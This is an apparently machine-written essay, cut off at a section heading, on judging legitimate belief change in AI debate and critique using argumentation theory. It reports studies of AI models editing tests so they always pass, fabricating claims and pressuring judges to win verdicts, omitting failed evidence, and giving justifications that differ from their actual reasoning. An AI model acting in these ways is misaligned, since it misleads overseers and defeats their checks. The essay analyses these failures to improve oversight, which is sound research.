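# Legitimate and illegitimate belief change in AI debate: criteria from argumentation theory and how far they can be checked

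## How debate and critique change a judge's mind

AI debate is a method of supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check. Two AI systems defend opposing answers to a question, and a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, reads the exchange and decides which answer is right. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate as a training method in which the judge's decision becomes the score that the two systems learn to raise. Debate is part of scalable oversight, the search for ways people can supervise systems more capable than they are. Critique is a closely related method in which an AI system points out flaws in a piece of work for a judge to weigh.

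Debate and critique both work by changing what a judge believes, which can happen through evidence but also through omission, pressure or sheer length. Philosophers and argumentation theorists have long tried to say which changes of mind are legitimate. Their criteria variously concern the quality of the reasons, the fairness of the discussion, the absence of manipulation, or the judge's grounds for trusting the speaker. Applying such criteria in oversight is difficult in practice because someone who cannot see the judge's thoughts has to be able to tell whether they were met.

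### The three protocols

In the original version of debate, two agents see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the whole exchange and names the winner, following an instruction such as "pick whoever said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum. Irving and colleagues illustrate it with a choice of holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge hears only this one line of objection and reply, not every consideration about beaches and climate. The design relies on two strong opponents steering that line to the deciding point, which they will do only if lying is harder than refuting a lie.

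Later experimenters had to decide what each participant could see. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) gave human debaters a short story that the judge could not read, a question about it, and two possible answers. Debaters could quote limited excerpts, which the software highlighted so that the judge knew they were verbatim. After every round, the judge stated a probability for each answer and chose whether to continue. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) replaced the human debaters with language models and fixed the length at three rounds. Both models wrote at the same time, each with a private scratchpad, and the judge read the finished transcript.

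In consultancy, a single expert with no opponent argues for an assigned answer, which is wrong half the time, while the judge asks questions and then decides. Michael and colleagues designed it as a worst-case stand-in for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the common practice of training a model on people's ratings of its output. Their judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. With AI debaters and human judges, Khan and colleagues measured accuracy of 88% for debate, 78% for consultancy and 60% for judges with no help. In both experiments the judges could not read the story, so part of the gain may come from debaters showing them passages from it. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, found that debate had little or no advantage over unaided judging on tasks where the judge could see everything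 the debaters saw. They also ran an "open" consultancy in which the consultant picks its own answer. The judges, which were weaker models, were equally convinced whether the consultant had picked the right answer or the wrong one.

In critique, the AI system comments on work that already exists. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained CriticGPT, a model that receives a question and an answer, usually code, and attaches comments to quoted passages of the answer. In one example, a function was meant to open files only inside a particular directory. The code checked whether a file's path began with the directory's name, and the critic pointed out that a directory with a similar name would pass. Human reviewers could keep, edit or delete such comments. In the earlier experiments of *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), model-written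 critiques helped people find more flaws at every level of severity. Critics also report bugs that do not exist, so the judge must assess the critique too.

Debate and critique overlap. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model proposed a solution and a second model, the critic, agreed or disagreed with it. Where this helped the judge, nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's opening message, and further rebuttals changed little.

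Most of these experiments report how often judges end up right, not how far the arguments moved them. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked judges for an answer and a confidence rating before and after each debate or consultancy. Debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy barely changed it (51.3% before, 48.8% after). Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. Comparing judges' answers before and after shows whether they changed their minds and in which direction, but it doesn't show what caused the change.

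### One patch, five routes to 80%

Suppose a judge must decide whether a software patch is safe to install, and reads a debate in which one debater defends the patch and another attacks it. The judge is 50% confident that the patch is safe before the debate and 80% confident after it. Her odds have gone from 1:1 to 4:1, so by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating on evidence, she has treated what she read as four times as likely if the patch is safe as if it is not. Any of the following could have caused this change.

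1. The rerun test: the debater shows her a test, and she runs it herself and sees it pass.
2. The debater's word: it tells her that the tests passed, and she believes it.
3. The omitted failure: it cites three tests that really did pass and leaves out one that failed.
4. The technical padding: it writes at length in specialist language that adds no evidence.
5. The thousand-step argument: it gives a proof of safety a thousand steps long, and the opponent finds no error.

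The rerun test is usually a good reason for the judge to change her mind, but how good depends on the test. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) points out that AI systems in slightly misconfigured coding environments often edit the test cases so that they always pass. A test that every patch passes should not move her at all. Her shift to 80% is right only if an unsafe patch would pass about a quarter as often as a safe one.

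A judge who takes a debater's word depends on the debater being trustworthy, and a judge at 50% is badly placed to tell. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that in conversations with language models, true and false claims were equally persuasive to people with low confidence. False claims were relatively less persuasive only to people who were already confident of the truth. AI judges can also start taking another model's word. For one pair of models, Elasky and colleagues found that the judge had done its own checking in 67–82% of its correct verdicts when no critic took part, but in only 16–31% when the transcript included a critic. With a critic, the judge had begun to summarize what the critic reported instead of testing it. Counting correct verdicts would not have revealed this change, because the percentages cover only verdicts that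 were correct.

Omission is the most common problem in consultancy. Michael and colleagues found that in 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to extract key evidence from a dishonest consultant. In a debate, an opponent who knows about the missing evidence can present it. But in 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest side had not made proper use of important evidence. Rhetoric and style accounted for only 8% of errors in each protocol. These judges were human, though. Khan and colleagues imposed strict word limits because they found that AI judges favoured longer arguments.

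*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) warns that a debate can grow too long for a person to follow. If an argument runs to a thousand steps, the opponent's silence could mean that the proof is sound or that it has a flaw neither side can locate. Debate theorists call this the obfuscated-argument problem. It is awkward because it can arise even when neither debater has done anything wrong.

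### What the reward depends on

All five routes give the debater the same score. Under the rule that Michael and colleagues used, a debater's score is the base-2 logarithm of the final probability the judge assigns to its answer. When the judge moves from 50% to 80% confidence that the patch is safe, the defender's score rises from −1 to −0.32, and the opponent, left with 20%, gets −2.32. The defender gains the same 0.68 whether it shows her a good test or overwhelms her with jargon, and whether or not the patch is safe. Only the judge's own score depends on the truth. She gets −0.32 if the patch is safe and −2.32 if it is not, minus a small penalty for each extra round.

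In that experiment, the scores only ranked people on a leaderboard. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a judge's verdicts to train a model. The model plays two parts, a generator that solves a mathematics problem and a critic that argues the solution is wrong. A weaker judge model, which is not trained, reads the visible text but not the private reasoning, and votes eight times. If r is the share of votes for the generator, the generator's reward is r and the critic's is 1 − r, so six votes out of eight give them 0.75 and 0.25. Reinforcement learning then makes the model more likely to produce whatever earned a high reward. The judge rules only on the final answer, and Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that a model can reach a right answer through flawed reasoning.

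A judge can also be right by what epistemologists call luck. Suppose the padding persuades her that the patch is safe, and it happens to be. Her belief is true, but she has no better reason for it than before. The philosopher Ernest Sosa distinguishes a performance that is accurate from one that is apt, meaning accurate through competence. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) applies his distinction to language models that act correctly while explaining their actions wrongly. The luck does no harm for a single patch, but it does in training, because training rewards the model for padding. The model will then pad again, and the next patch may be unsafe.

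Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained small language models to act as prosecutors in historical London trials, with a fixed list of evidence and no opponent. The models were rewarded for shifting a simulated juror's belief, apart from a minor term for correct formatting. After training, they used over 25% more kinds of illegitimate strategy per game, such as misrepresentation and pressure on the juror to change his mind. Against a juror who was hard to persuade, fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six. Logical argument was also associated with larger belief shifts, but the reward did not distinguish it from fabrication. A trained critic can restrain such judge hacking, which means winning verdicts through the judge's errors, though critics learn to do it too.

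Debate is for questions whose answers nobody can look up. On those questions, how the judge came to her belief is much of the evidence about whether to rely on it. When overseers know the answers, it is better to measure how often verdicts are right and reward accordingly, but then they don't need debate, since they could reward correct answers directly.

### What a criterion can be about

A standard for legitimate belief change might assess the argument, by checking whether the premises are true and support the conclusion as strongly as the judge now believes it. It might instead assess the procedure, for example by checking whether both sides had a chance to answer and who had to prove what. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk by a debate researcher, suggests a procedural rule that judges accept arguments only from debaters who are visibly working in good faith, with the opposing debater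 helping to enforce it.

Other standards concern the means of influence. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, define rational persuasion as influence through facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence that the target can scrutinize, and manipulation as influence that deliberately bypasses the target's capacity to reason. They consider the process of manipulation harmful even when its outcome is harmless. In experiments with 10,101 people, they found that how often a model's messages contained manipulative cues did not consistently predict how much people changed their beliefs or behaviour. An overseer who counts cues therefore measures attempts at manipulation, and may learn little about what changed the judge's mind. Finally, a standard can concern whether what the judge knows about the debater's competence, honesty and incentives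 justifies taking its word.

These standards can lead to different verdicts on the patch. In the omitted-failure route, each statement is true and the debater may have followed every rule of the exchange, yet the selection misleads. The padding may surround a sound argument that the judge never took in. The thousand-step proof may be valid, fairly debated and honestly meant, and she may still have no adequate ground for believing it. When she takes the debater's word, there is hardly any argument to assess, so her belief would fail a standard for arguments even if it might meet a standard for trust.

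### What makes a criterion checkable

A criterion is checkable if an overseer can test whether a debate meets it, the test has a known error rate, and testing takes less work than settling the disputed question. The overseer is whoever runs the protocol and must decide whether to use the verdict, and is sometimes also the judge.

The demand for an error rate follows the logic of interactive proofs, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, argue that a check counts as evidence only if it has a known chance of exposing a false claim, however the AI system answers. Their example is a conference schedule that is claimed to have no conflicts. If the schedule must satisfy J requirements and the organizer checks one at random, a faulty schedule fails the check with probability at least 1/J. People also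 make mistakes while checking, so each further check protects against false claims but gives a true claim another chance to fail. The error rate should therefore include both false claims that pass and true claims that fail.

Checking steps at random saves the judge much work only when errors are common or when one error spreads to many places. If exactly one step of the thousand-step argument is wrong, the judge must check 950 randomly chosen steps to have a 95% chance of including it, which is almost as much work as reading all of them. She must also recognize the error when she sees it.

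Checks also differ in what the overseer needs in order to run them.

| What the check needs | What it could establish about the patch | Existing example or obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| The transcript alone | Whether the defender answered the opponent's objection, or contradicted itself | Word limits on each speech |
| Outside sources or tools | Whether the tests pass, and whether the full log contains a failure | The software that verifies quotations for Khan and colleagues |
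| Repeated runs with altered debates | Whether a judge still reaches 80% without the padding | Khan and colleagues' second judgment of each debate, with the debaters' order swapped |
| Knowledge of the debater's aims | Whether it knew of the failed test and left it out in order to mislead | Private reasoning may omit what drove the output |

The grades run roughly from the least to the most demanding checks, but an easy check can be narrow. Software that matches quotations against a source almost never errs about the wording, but it cannot detect a sentence that the debater chose not to quote. Repeated runs give direct evidence of what moved the judge. They are easy with an AI judge, which can start afresh each time, but a person remembers the first version, so the overseer needs a second person and must allow for differences between the two. The debater's aims are the hardest to establish.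 In an experiment, the researchers partly know them because they wrote the instructions. Outside an experiment, the overseer may be able to read the debater's private reasoning, but as Zhang and colleagues note, a model's written reasoning can leave out factors that biased its answer. A criterion that depends on intent may therefore describe exactly what was wrong with omitting the failure, yet give the overseer nothing to test.

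## Good reasons: standards for judging an argument

On one view, a judge is right to change her mind when the argument she heard gives her good reason to. If the patch's defender offers premises that the judge has reason to believe, and those premises give strong enough support to the claim that the patch is safe, her move from 50% to 80% confidence is legitimate. Otherwise it is a mistake, even if the debater was honest.

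In classical logic, an argument is sound if its premises are true and guarantee its conclusion. Hardly any argument about a software patch is sound in this sense, because passing any number of tests does not guarantee safety. Informal logic, a field that took shape in the 1970s, studies arguments as they occur in public debate, law and medicine. Its standards allow a good argument to leave some doubt about its conclusion.

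### Acceptable, relevant and sufficient

The best-known standard, from Ralph Johnson and J. Anthony Blair's textbook *Logical Self-Defense* (1977), requires an argument's premises to be acceptable, relevant and sufficient. Many systems of informal logic now follow it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informal Logic*. The philosopher Trudy Govier uses nearly the same three tests. In her definitions, collected in Allen's *Trudy Govier and Premise Adequacy* (2013), a premise is acceptable if it is reasonable for the person addressed to accept it, and relevant if its truth would count in favour of the conclusion's truth. The premises are sufficient, or give "good grounds" in Govier's words, if together they make it rational to accept the conclusion.

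Debate judges often state probabilities, so relevance and sufficiency can be expressed in numbers. Suppose 95% of safe patches pass a certain test, and so do 60% of unsafe ones. A safe patch is about 1.6 times as likely to pass as an unsafe one, so a pass is relevant evidence of safety. It should raise a judge's probability that the patch is safe from 50% to about 61%. It is not sufficient to raise it from 50% to 80%, which would require a ratio of four. Textbooks give no figure for how much support is enough, but a debate judge sets one by stating a probability.

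Doubt about a premise also limits how far a judge should change her belief. Suppose she starts at 50%, and a debater reports a test result with a likelihood ratio of four, which would move her to 80% if she were sure the report was genuine. If she is only 70% sure, and an invented report would not be evidence either way, she should end at 71% (0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 50%).

*Groundwork in the Theory of Argumentation* (Hitchcock 2014) lists a matching kind of fallacy for each test: problematic premise, irrelevant reason and hasty conclusion. For example, "The patch passed on my machine, so it is safe on every machine" is a hasty conclusion.

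Blair (2012), in *Relevance, Acceptability, and Sufficiency Today*, still defends the tests, but "in much-modified roles". Botting (2013), in *The Irrelevance Of Relevance*, argues that a theory of relevance is neither possible nor desirable, and that informal logic does well enough with judgments of relevance that nobody can analyse further. If he is right, an overseer can ask people whether a premise is relevant to a conclusion, but cannot replace their judgments with a rule.

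### Acceptable to whom?

A judge and a software engineer may differ about which premises are reasonable to accept. Govier holds that a premise must be reasonable for the person addressed to accept. According to Allen, she counts a premise as acceptable if another good argument supports it, if it is common knowledge, or if it rests on suitable testimony or a proper appeal to authority. She counts it as unacceptable if it contradicts another premise, if it is too vague for anyone to know what evidence would support it, or if only someone who already believed the conclusion would accept it.

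A more permissive view is that a premise is acceptable when the audience accepts it. *A Critical-Rationalist Approach To Premise Acceptability* (2010) defends a version of this view, on which people accept what others assert unless they have a reason not to. In a debate, the opponent's job is to supply such reasons. But if neither the judge nor the opponent knows that a premise is false, the judge can accept it, and it then meets this standard.

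One could instead require that premises be true. Allen suggests keeping both requirements for different purposes: a good argument has true premises, and an argument is good relative to an audience if the audience is justified in accepting its premises as true. Both are useful in AI oversight. A judge who relies on a test log she had good reason to trust has done nothing wrong, even if someone forged it, but the overseer still should not want a debater to learn that forging logs works.

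This disagreement reflects another one about what arguments are for. Lumer (2005) sorts theories of argument by what a successful argument is supposed to produce. Rhetorical theories aim at persuasion, consensus theories at agreement reached under certain restrictions, and epistemological theories at knowledge or justified belief. *In Defense of the Objective Epistemic Approach to Argumentation* (Biro and Siegel, 2006) defends the third kind by pointing out that people can persuade with bad arguments and fail to persuade with good ones. If persuading were what made an argument good, it would make no sense to say that someone persuaded a judge with a bad one. This point is especially relevant to AI debate because the debater's reward already measures persuasion, so a standard based on persuasion would add nothing to it.

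In *The Epistemological Theory of Argument*, Lumer describes how an argument produces justified belief. The premises list conditions that would make the conclusion true or probable, and the hearer checks that they hold. Her justified belief then consists of the belief and at least some memory of the checking, which she needs if she later has to revise the belief. Lumer assumes that the hearer is attentive, open-minded and able to follow the argument. By this account, the thousand-step proof gives the judge no justified belief of the kind an argument provides, because she has not checked the steps. The same is true of the AI judges that Elasky and colleagues saw summarizing a critic's report instead of testing it.

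Goldman (2004), in *An Epistemological Approach to Argumentation*, applies the approach to circular arguments, which have no formal defect but can still be objectionable as sources of knowledge. Biro and Siegel argue that the fault can lie with the arguer rather than the argument. In their example, all the members of a club attended the University of Texas, and Twardowski is a member, so Twardowski attended the University of Texas. Someone who learned the first premise by asking every member, including Twardowski, where he had studied is arguing in a circle. But if the club has a bylaw admitting only people who attended that university, anyone could learn the premise from the bylaw without first knowing where Twardowski studied. Biro and Siegel conclude that the arguer who asked every member begs the question but the argument does not, because the premise can be learned independently of the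 conclusion, even though he didn't learn it that way.

This standard lets an overseer assess an argument without knowing how the debater came by it. That is useful because an AI debater defending an assigned answer may not believe its own premises. The drawback is that the standard doesn't assess how the judge came to her belief either.

Huss (2005) objects that the epistemic approach gives people less usable advice than consensus theories do. A judge told to accept only arguments that justify belief still does not know what to do next. Defenders reply that agreement is the wrong goal because a conclusion can satisfy the rules of a discussion and still be plainly unreasonable (Siegel and Biro 2010, *The pragma-dialectician's dilemma*). *Arguing with Arguments* (Siegel 2023) accepts that people can fairly evaluate arguments in several ways but gives epistemic norms priority. Huss still has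 a point about usability, which is the same problem as checking whether an argument meets the epistemic standard.

### Schemes and critical questions

Argumentation schemes partly meet it. Douglas Walton, Chris Reed and Fabrizio Macagno catalogued dozens of common patterns of argument, such as argument from analogy and argument from consequences. Each pattern supports its conclusion only by default and comes with critical questions that can defeat the argument. In an argument from expert opinion, roughly, an expert in a field asserts a claim that belongs to that field, so the claim is presumably true.

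Suppose the patch's defender writes, "Dr Rao, a cryptographer, reviewed the patch and says it is safe." *Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation* (Calvo Figueras and Agerri, 2025) lists critical questions for an invented argument about a doctor and sunscreen. The table applies these questions to Dr Rao and adds Govier's condition that the field be a genuine area of knowledge.

| Critical question | A possible answer for the patch | How to find out |
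|---|---|---|
| Is she an expert in this field? | She knows encryption, but the patch changes how the program handles memory | Look up her published work |
| Is the field a genuine area of knowledge? | Yes for finding memory errors, less clearly for predicting every future attack | General knowledge |
| What were her exact words? | "I found no problems in the encryption code" | Read the review |
| Do other experts agree? | A second reviewer asked for changes | Read the other reviews |
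| Is she trustworthy, or might she be biased? | She wrote part of the patch | Check the list of contributors, which may not reveal every interest |
| Does her claim fit the known evidence? | One test fails on older machines | Run the tests |

Given these answers, the appeal to Dr Rao fails, because she is speaking outside her field, said something narrower than the defender reported, and has a stake in the result. With other answers, it would have been a good reason to think the patch safe. The scheme breaks one hard question into several, some of which are much easier to answer than others. Anyone can compare the defender's quotation with the review in a minute, but checking whether the claim fits the known evidence may mean investigating the patch from scratch.

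An argument that answers every critical question on a standard list may still be weak. *Critical Questions Generation* (Calvo Figueras and Agerri, 2024) found that these lists miss some valid questions. Language models generated valid questions that the lists lacked, many of them about evidence, consequences and definitions.

### The same pattern, good and bad

People could hardly manage without appeals to authority, although traditional lists of fallacies include them. In one example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, researchers sent wine to the International Space Station for about a year. Twelve sommeliers then compared it with bottles of the same vintages that had stayed on Earth, and found that it tasted different. Nearly everyone who believes this relies on the sommeliers' authority. That is reasonable, because the sommeliers were judging taste, which is their field, and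 did not know which wine was which. It would be fallacious to cite them on whether the wine had become safer to drink.

Attacks on character, known as ad hominem arguments, work similarly. If a debater asks the judge to take its word that the tests passed, evidence that it lied earlier is relevant, because her only reason to believe the claim is that the debater made it. The debater's record is irrelevant if she has run the tests herself. In a debate over two opposing answers, the judge also knows from the start that one side is defending a wrong answer. Either side can write "My opponent is lying to you" in any debate, so the accusation gives her almost no information, while a quotation that shows the opponent contradicting itself gives her some.

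A detector that looks for the wording of a fallacy will therefore flag good arguments along with bad ones. According to the encyclopedia, theorists also disagree about which fallacies to list and how to define particular ones. Some theorists define fallacies as violations of the rules of discussion, while Mark Battersby and Sharon Bailin define them as patterns of argument that persuade more than they should, given how much they prove. This last definition comes closest to what an overseer fears from judge hacking, but it cannot be applied from the text alone, because one has to know both how strong the argument is and how strongly it moves judges.

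### Where the argument and the belief come apart

Suppose the defender shows the judge a well-designed test whose result justifies 80% confidence. The judge could follow it, but she skims it and moves to 80% because the technical vocabulary around it impresses her. The argument passes all three tests, and her confidence matches what it supports. Epistemologists would say that she has a good reason for her belief but does not hold the belief for that reason. Biro and Siegel's standard does not cover her mistake, because it concerns only the argument. Lumer's account does cover it, because she never did the checking that the argument was meant to guide.

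A standard for arguments is not enough on its own to make a change of mind legitimate. A judge may hear a good argument based on a test but be persuaded by the vocabulary used to present it. An overseer reading the transcript would see a good argument followed by a suitable change of mind. Asking the judge to explain her verdict might not help, since she could sincerely cite the test. The overseer would learn more by rerunning the debate with the same vocabulary but without the test.

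Suppose the defender argues that the patch must be safe because nobody has reported a problem since its release an hour ago. The patch is in fact safe, so the judge reaches the correct verdict by believing the argument. The premise is true and slightly relevant, but it comes nowhere near supporting 80%. The argument rightly fails the standard, yet an overseer who knew the answer and counted correct verdicts would record a success. Scoring by verdicts can also penalize the better argument because, as Biro and Siegel note, an excellent argument can have a false conclusion when a premise that people had good reason to believe turns out to be false.

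Good arguments presumably lead to true conclusions more often than bad ones do, since otherwise there would be little point in asking for them. Researchers have to measure how much more often, using questions with known answers. A bad argument is not evidence that its conclusion is false. If a judge first gives a claim a 50% chance of being true, and then discovers that the only argument that changed her mind was worthless, she should return to 50% rather than go below it.

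### Cross-examining a model by scheme

In *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026) used argumentation schemes and Govier's tests to cross-examine AI models automatically. They gave nine models 200 moral dilemmas with no clearly preferable option. Each model reasoned about the dilemma, then gave a verdict and a justification. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the scheme that best described the argument, usually from a list of thirteen, and adapted that scheme's critical questions to the dilemma. The original model answered them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 then separately scored each answer, followed by the defence as a whole, for acceptability, relevance and good grounds, marking each test as not met, partly met or fully met.

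Most models defended their positions well. The scorers recorded at least one outright failure in 18.2% of cases, and about two thirds of these came from Claude Sonnet 4.6, which failed in 54.8% of its cases, and Llama 3.3, which failed in 50.6%. Llama's rate is partly due to its often not following the required answer format. The other seven models failed in between 1.0% and 12.8% of cases. In nearly all the failures, the reasons given were insufficient. Acceptability failures were rare, and relevance failures were below 0.5% for every model.

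This is a problem for an overseer because sufficiency takes the most work to check of the three tests. Software can match a quotation to its source, and a reader can usually see whether a premise is on topic. But deciding whether the premises justify 80% confidence that a patch is safe requires weighing nearly everything that bears on its safety, which is most of the original question.

The low-scoring defences were about as long as the high-scoring ones but contained 50% more hedging words, such as "might" and "perhaps". The models seldom contradicted themselves and more often qualified a claim after a critical question challenged it. Henselmans and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring cannot distinguish a justified qualification from an evasive one. A debater who admits under questioning that its test covers only one operating system could therefore lose marks for being honest.

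They also ran the procedure twice for each dilemma, once on the model's reasoning before the verdict and once on the justification it gave afterwards. They left out GPT-5.4's reasoning because it was encrypted, and had only summaries of the reasoning for two other models. Depending on the model, the reasoning and the justification used the same scheme in only 58–80% of dilemmas. Argument from consequences made up about 8% of the reasoning and 16% of the justifications. One model did all the classifying, so some of these differences may come from inconsistent labelling. Still, the results suggest that a judge often reads a different argument from the one that led the model to its answer. A judge who thinks she is inspecting the model's reasons may therefore be mistaken, although by Biro and Siegel's standard this does not make the argument worse.

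The procedure has no known error rate. The two scorers agreed in 89.6% of cases on whether a defence had failed, but failures were uncommon, and two scorers who each flagged 18.2% of defences at random would agree about 70% of the time. On the models that failed most, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3, the scorers disagreed in 29% and 30% of cases. Agreement also doesn't show that the scorers were right, because people reviewed only the 352 disagreements and would have missed any mistake both scorers made.

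Henselmans and colleagues suggest using the procedure as a minimal filter for defences that contradict themselves or rest on false premises. That seems a fair estimate of what it can do now. Their dilemmas have no agreed answers, so the results cannot show whether well-defended answers are more often correct. Finding out would require running the same cross-examination on questions with known answers, such as the reading-comprehension questions used in the debate studies by Michael and colleagues and by Khan and colleagues.

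Chang and Chang (2026), in *TRACE*, propose recording such a check in a fixed format that stores every claim with its evidence, the objections to it and the verdict, so that an overseer could see which critical questions remained unanswered. They have specified how to test the format but have not yet reported results.

### Can models write the questions?

Automated cross-examination depends on asking good questions. Calvo Figueras and Agerri built a benchmark from 220 passages of real argument, taken from sources such as the 2016 US presidential debates and the BBC radio programme *Moral Maze*. Journalists and fact-checkers labelled about 5,000 critical questions as useful, unhelpful or invalid. A question was useful if its answer could challenge an argument in the passage. Even after three rounds of work on the guidelines, the annotators' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was only 0.54,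 where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Of the eleven language models tested, the best wrote useful questions about 57% of the time. Recognizing useful questions was harder. When models labelled questions directly from the written guidelines, their agreement with people never exceeded 0.1. Agreement rose to 0.57 when Claude 3.5 Sonnet could match a new question to one that people had already labelled, but an overseer facing a new argument has no labelled questions to match against.

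Thirteen teams then competed on this benchmark in a shared task, described in *Overview of the Critical Questions Generation Shared Task* (Calvo Figueras, Bengoetxea and colleagues, 2025). Each system wrote three questions for each of 34 passages, 102 questions in all. Of the winning system's questions, 67.6% were useful, compared with 62.7% of the runner-up's, a difference of five questions. The better of the two baselines, a language model with a simple prompt, reached 52.9%. The scoring software alone had put the runner-up first, with 61.8% against the winner's 50.0%. The ranking changed because people then labelled the questions that the software could not match.

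Three of the top four teams found that it helped to tell their systems which schemes a passage contained, while others saw no gain and got stiff, repetitive questions. The winning team had its model write four questions with the schemes and four without, and then choose three of the eight. The team's paper, *ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025* (Favero, Frases and colleagues, 2025), reports a test of this method with two small open models, one to write the questions and one to choose among them. Of the chosen questions, 59.3% were useful, compared with 55.9% for random choices and 93.5% for perfect ones. The eight questions nearly always included three useful ones, but the second model mostly failed to pick them out. If the same holds in debate, the judge's ability to recognize a good objection is a weaker point than the critic's ability to raise one. Another team had two models debate whether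 a question was useful while a third picked the winner, and this worked less well than asking a single model.

The models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones probably write better questions. But even a good question doesn't settle whether an argument holds up. "Do other experts agree?" is a useful question to ask about Dr Rao even if every expert does agree, so someone still has to find the answer and decide how it affects the argument.

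### What a fallacy detector's flag is worth

An overseer might use a classifier that reads each argument and flags the fallacious ones. Suppose 10% of arguments are fallacious, and the classifier correctly judges 90% of fallacious arguments and 90% of sound ones. Out of 1,000 arguments, it would flag 90 of the 100 fallacious ones and 90 of the 900 sound ones, so half of its 180 flags would be wrong.

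In general, if p is the share of arguments that are fallacious, s the share of fallacious arguments that the detector flags, and f the share of sound arguments that it flags by mistake, the share of flags that are correct is

sp / (sp + f(1 − p)).

If 10% of arguments are fallacious (p) and the detector flags 90% of those (s), the share of sound arguments it wrongly flags (f) would have to fall to about 1% for nine in ten flags to be correct. If only 1% of arguments were fallacious, one in twelve of the original detector's flags would be correct. The overseer can rely more on the absence of a flag, since only 10 of the 820 arguments that the detector passes in the first example are fallacious.

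An accuracy figure therefore means little unless the mix of cases is known. In the critical-questions benchmark, 67% of the questions in the part that developers could see were useful, compared with 43% in the hidden test set. A classifier that labelled every question useful would have been 67% accurate on the first and 43% accurate on the second without having learned anything. Several teams reported that their classifiers leaned towards labelling questions useful.

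False flags also accumulate over a long debate. If the detector's errors are independent, an honest debater who makes twenty sound arguments has an 88% chance of at least one false flag. A judge who treated any flag as disqualifying would reject most honest debaters who made that many arguments.

One remedy is to use the detector only to decide which arguments to check again. If a second check, also 90% accurate, examines the 180 flagged arguments, it should confirm 81 of the fallacious ones and only 9 of the sound ones, so nine in ten confirmed flags are correct. However, the two checks together miss 19 of the original 100 fallacies. The calculation also assumes that the checks make unrelated mistakes. If both are language models that treat any appeal to authority as a fallacy, the second will confirm many of the first's false flags.

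## Fair procedure: rules for conducting a discussion

An overseer could set rules for the discussion and accept whatever change of mind results, instead of grading every argument. The judge's move from 50% to 80% confidence that the patch is safe would then be legitimate if both debaters were free to speak, answered each other's challenges and kept to the rules. People accept a court's verdict for a similar reason, because the trial was fair. This approach is attractive for oversight because checking whether a debater answered a question is usually easier than checking whether the answer was right.

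The best-known set of such rules comes from pragma-dialectics, a theory of argumentation that Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst began developing at the University of Amsterdam in the 1970s.

### The critical discussion

The theory describes an ideal exchange, called a critical discussion, in which two people try to resolve a difference of opinion on its merits. One defends a position and the other doubts it. They resolve the difference when the defender gives up the position or the doubter stops doubting it.

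*The Pragma-Dialectical Approach to the Fallacies Revisited* (van Eemeren and Garssen, 2023) divides a discussion between two people into four stages. In the confrontation stage, they make clear what they disagree about. In the opening stage, they settle who will defend what, and which facts and rules they both accept. In the argumentation stage, the defender argues for the claim and the doubter questions the defence. In the concluding stage, they decide whether the defence has succeeded. Real discussions are less orderly, and people often skip the opening stage because they take their common ground for granted.

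Ten rules apply to these stages. The table lists them in plain words, each with an invented violation from the debate about the patch.

| Rule | In plain words | A violation |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom | Do not stop the other side from stating a position or doubting one | "Anyone who questions this patch wants users to be hacked" |
| Obligation to defend | Defend your position when asked | "It is obviously safe, and I won't waste time on that" |
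| Standpoint | Attack only positions the other side has taken | The opponent attacks the claim that the patch can never fail, which nobody made |
| Relevance | Use only arguments that bear on your position | "The team worked on it for months" |
| Unexpressed premise | Do not invent the other side's unstated assumptions or disown your own | The defender argues from the tests to safety, then denies assuming that the tests cover the dangerous cases |
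| Starting point | Do not pretend that something is agreed, or deny that it is | "We both accept that the test suite is complete" |
| Validity | Reasoning that you spell out in full must be logically valid | "All safe patches pass. This one passed. So it must be safe" |
| Argument scheme | Other reasoning must follow a suitable pattern, correctly applied | The defender cites a cryptographer on memory handling |
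| Concluding | Drop a position whose defence has failed, and drop doubts that the other side has conclusively answered | The defender withdraws its only argument but still maintains that the patch is safe |
| Language use | Speak clearly, and do not deliberately misread the other side | "Safe" means "passes the tests" in one speech and "cannot be hacked" in the next |

In pragma-dialectics, a fallacy is any move that breaks one of these rules and so hinders resolving the disagreement on its merits. Invalid logic is only one kind of fallacy. The definition separates cases that older lists of fallacies group together as appeals to authority. A debater that writes "You can take it from me that the patch is safe" breaks the obligation-to-defend rule, because it offers its word in place of a defence. If its only defence is praise for its own expertise, it breaks the relevance rule. Citing an expert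 from the wrong field breaks the argument scheme rule.

### Where an AI debate departs from the model

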